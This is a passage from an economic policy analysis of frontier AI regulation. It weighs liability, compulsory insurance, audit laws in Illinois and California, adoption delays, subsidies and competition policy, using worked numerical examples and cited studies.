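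The effect of liability also depends on the developer's ability to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company treats any loss greater than its assets as equal to them. It may therefore take too little care, and may run a business it would close if it had to pay for all the damage.

Suppose a disaster would cost strangers $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, a developer with $30 billion in assets would skip the precaution because it would save only $150 million in expected payments. Under a negligence rule, the same developer would take the precaution because doing so would free it from liability, saving $300 million in expected payments. In this example, a negligence rule would lead developers with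 more than $20 billion in assets to take the precaution, while strict liability would do so only for those with more than $40 billion. Neither rule works for a catastrophe that costs far more than any company owns.

A court applying a negligence rule has to know which precautions were reasonable, and that is difficult when developers disagree about how to test a new model. Under strict liability the court needs to know less about precautions, but under either rule the victims must show that the model caused the harm. If an attacker used models from three companies to break into a hospital, it would be hard to say which one mattered. The attacker is also liable but probably can't pay. A court could make the developers cover the shortfall, but only if it could identify the models used.

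Liability tends to burden large developers more than small ones, because large developers have more to lose. That may help competition, but it gives a start-up with few assets little reason to be careful with a dangerous model. A large company could exploit this by moving risky work into a poorly funded subsidiary. Shavell's possible remedies include making parent companies liable and threatening managers with criminal penalties. Parent liability works to the extent that the parent has money and can control the subsidiary.

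### Insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Without such a law, a developer with $30 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of cover, since 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, companies that don't mind risk buy no cover, and neither do risk-averse companies with few assets.

Whether compulsory insurance improves safety depends on whether the insurer can check what precautions the developer takes. In the disaster example, a fair premium for full cover is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. If the insurer can check for the precaution, the developer spends $200 million on it to save $500 million in premiums. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the developer skips the precaution. Insurance could then reduce safety,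 because an uninsured developer with $50 billion of assets would have taken the precaution to protect them.

An insurer could probably verify that a developer stores model parameters on isolated computers, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the developer's researchers took a worrying test result seriously. Reliable audits would therefore make compulsory insurance more useful.

Insurers can also exclude particular losses from a policy. If they excluded cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, a developer could hold a large policy and still have no cover for the harm to the hospital. A mandate would therefore have to specify which harms the policy must cover. If no insurer would sell that cover, the mandate would amount to a ban. An insurer that did cover a catastrophe might also be unable to pay the claims.

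Some governments might instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which favors large developers. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose expected losses are about $100,000 but whose worst accident would cost several million. A rule that demanded $2 million in assets would exclude owners who had less than that, even if they were willing to pay the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that financial requirements can improve safety but may shut out companies with few assets.

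Even full insurance doesn't lead a company with market power to make the right decision about whether to operate. It receives only part of the gains from trade, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might close a service whose benefits to customers justified keeping it open.

### Audits and safety standards

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year. The law also requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

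These audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework but don't require a particular level of safety, so a developer that follows a weak framework could receive a clean report. In the running example, the seller might promise to prevent 5 units of harm, prevent exactly 5 and pass, although the efficient amount is 20. Audits are more useful when customers value a promise but can't check whether it is kept.

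A safety law's effect also depends on its penalties and on when its duties begin. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (Da Costa) puts the penalties at $3 million. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 23 minutes at its third-quarter rate, so a penalty would matter mainly because of the publicity. The audit duties don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and developers may replace their best models several times before then.

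California chose a voluntary system for auditing AI. Its law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop the requirements for becoming an "independent verification organization", which developers can hire to assess the risks of their AI systems. If somebody sues a developer over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This could give developers a reason to seek audits and courts a better idea of what reasonable care involves. CIO Dive reports that California also created a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

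SB 813 allows a company to pay its own auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may still be lenient, as competing vehicle-testing centers were in New York. The state could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself or by having a second auditor check some of the work.

If qualified auditors are scarce, a law that requires audits could cause the opposite problem by giving the few available firms power over the price of an audit. *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* finds a similar effect in environmental policy, where the best pollution tax depends partly on the market power of the companies that sell pollution controls.

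Fixed audit costs favor large developers. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Illinois revenue threshold spares smaller companies this cost, but it exempts them even if they release a dangerous model. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is when the developer gives it away.

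Differences between state laws add to the cost. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine sees the laws of California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026), so a developer would be reluctant to leave them.

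The European Union's AI Act also relies partly on disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must give some documentation to authorities and to companies that build on their models, and must publish a summary of their training content. Who receives the information affects both safety and competition. A regulator can demand repairs if it receives a detailed account of a model's weaknesses, but publishing that account could help attackers or rivals.

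To set a required level of safety, a regulator has to know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. In the running example, requiring all 40 units of harm to be prevented would cost 40 per unit and leave total gains of 600, less than the 800 with no policy. A fixed list of required tests can also become obsolete, and developers may then train their models to pass the tests without making them safer.

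### Slowing adoption while harms are uncertain

All of these policies are easier to design once the harm is known. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

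Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. A sector should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g₁)]

O and N measure the quality of the old and new technologies, which improve at rates g₀ and g₁. The sector produces αN with the new technology and suffers damage of δN if it still uses that technology after a disaster. The current belief that the new technology is dangerous is μ. If it is dangerous, a disaster arrives at rate λ. The chance that the sector can't switch back to the old technology is η, and the discount rate for future losses is ρ.

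In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. By their formula, the first sectors adopt sooner when improvement is faster, after about 9 years rather than 18. Later sectors wait longer because faster progress also makes the technology more destructive if it turns out to be harmful.

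These figures are too uncertain to guide policy directly. The most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use AI. If people discover problems mainly by using AI, a slow rollout also slows learning, and a limited trial would be better than waiting. The model also assumes that the disaster's timing doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted it.

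Private companies adopt too early in the model because they ignore part of the damage. A tax on each sector can correct this:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − g₁)

Here γ is the part of the damage that the company itself would suffer. The regulator has to know how likely each sector is to get stuck and how much of the damage falls on others. A single tax for all sectors works only if the sectors most dangerous for society are also the most dangerous for the companies in them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest social media as an exception, because AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a platform and disastrous for democracy.

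A less demanding policy is to ban the technology temporarily in the sectors where it could do the most damage and allow it elsewhere. The regulator has to identify those sectors but doesn't have to calculate a tax for each. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if companies in every sector ignore part of the damage. But a badly chosen ban could keep a useful tool out of hospitals for years. It would also hurt a start-up that sold only to hospitals more than a large developer with customers in every industry.

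In the model, companies switch technology without paying for access, so it leaves out the developer's market power. A high access price already slows adoption, but a temporary ban is much better targeted. The ban needs an end date or a clear test for lifting it.

### Subsidies

Governments could pay for safety research instead of requiring developers to do it. In the running example, suppose public research halves the cost of safety effort to s²/80 per unit. A single seller with no reason to protect strangers still makes no effort, so total gains stay at 800. If a standard requires the seller to prevent 20 units of harm, the research saves it 5 per unit. It then sells 37.5 units, and total gains rise from 1,137.5 to about 1,359. Safety research is worth more when a rule or incentive leads developers to use the results.

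Published research helps small developers as well as large ones. But if the government pays a developer for work it would have done anyway, the money replaces private spending and safety doesn't change. To avoid this, the agency awarding the money has to know what the developer would otherwise have spent, and Anthropic, for one, doesn't disclose its spending on safety. The agency must also judge which research is promising, and it may rely on advice from the companies that want the grants.

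Subsidies for using AI carry another risk. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that sets both a fee per use and the openness of its model, meaning the information, tools and rights that make the model easier to adapt. An app company that has learned to work with the model may still switch to a new competitor later. The developer sometimes charges a low fee at first so that the app company gains more experience with its model and stays.

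A subsidy for each use can make the developer give up this strategy. In one illustration, the government pays 0.5 per use and the developer raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the app company's net payment rises from 0.8 to 2.0. The developer also makes the model less open. The app company then invests less in its product, and users are worse off even before counting the cost to taxpayers.

The same subsidy can also work well if the developer was already charging the high fee and restricting openness to keep the app company. A small subsidy can then lead it to open the model fully. The app company, its users and both developers gain, though perhaps by less than the subsidy costs. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the established developer captures all public spending. To predict the effect, a government would have to know how much of its experience an app company could reuse with another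 model.

They also cite evidence from other markets. More generous housing vouchers raised rents but improved the homes little, and subsidized fertilizer partly replaced fertilizer that farmers would have bought anyway. A government that wants more safety is therefore more likely to get it by paying for specific research than by subsidizing AI use.

### Competition policy

Lower prices help buyers, but their effect on everyone else depends on the safety policy already in place. Suppose competition turns the single seller in the running example into many price-takers. With no safety policy, total gains fall from 800 to 0. With the standard, they fall from 1,137.5 to 1,050, because price-takers sell too many units, each of which still does 20 of harm. With the charge on harm, they rise from 937.5 to 1,250, the best possible outcome. Competition and the charge therefore work well together, though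 each has serious problems by itself.

Governments can promote competition by blocking mergers, stopping a developer from cutting off rivals, or making it easier for customers to switch suppliers. These rules mostly restrict large companies, so they are less likely than audits to keep small ones out of the market. To use them well, authorities need to know which models customers regard as substitutes, and that can change within months. They also have to consider that competition lowers profits, leaving a developer with less money for training and less to lose in a disaster.

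Forcing developers to open their models can fail to help new competitors, for the same reason the usage subsidy can fail. Xu and colleagues find that a developer that can no longer hope to keep an app company as a customer may abandon its low introductory fee. The app company may then do less with a fully open model than with a partly closed one. This problem can disappear if the app company can apply its experience to other models, so rules that make switching easier may be safer than requiring full openness.

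Their model leaves out safety, and requiring developers to publish an AI model's parameters would let anyone remove its safeguards. A rule that let customers move their stored data and test results to another developer would promote competition without this danger.

Blocking mergers can also backfire. If a developer buys an app company, it no longer charges that company a fee, and the app can improve faster. But the app's users may lose access to a better model from a rival. In Xu and colleagues' model, a full merger is more likely to help when experience with one model is very valuable and hard to reuse with another, and more likely to hurt otherwise.

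### The case against intervention

Some writers would leave most of these decisions to the market. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock themselves expect AI to be harder to regulate effectively than earlier technologies.

A rule can also outlast its usefulness. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* argues that the American environmental review law, which took effect in 1970, had obvious costs almost from the beginning, yet serious efforts to reform it are recent. An AI safety rule could last just as long if auditors and established developers came to depend on it. Da Costa reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois law while an industry trade group opposed it. OpenAI may sincerely want more safety, but it can also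 afford an audit more easily than most of its competitors.

The running example shows roughly how confident a regulator should be that the harm is large before imposing a safety standard. Suppose the harm per unit is either 40 or 10, and the regulator must choose between no policy and a standard that makes the seller spend 10 per unit on safety. If the harm is 40, the standard raises total gains by 337.5. If it is 10, the seller spends too much to remove a small harm, and total gains fall by 162.5. The standard is worthwhile if the chance of the greater harm is above about a third. If administering the standard costs another 100, the chance has to be above about 53%.

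A government that is unsure how much harm to expect can start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as incident reports and confidential access for inspectors. These would help it estimate the harm before it sets a costly standard. This approach works for bad advice and minor leaks, which leave time to correct the rule. It is much riskier for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the epidemic might be the first clear evidence of harm.
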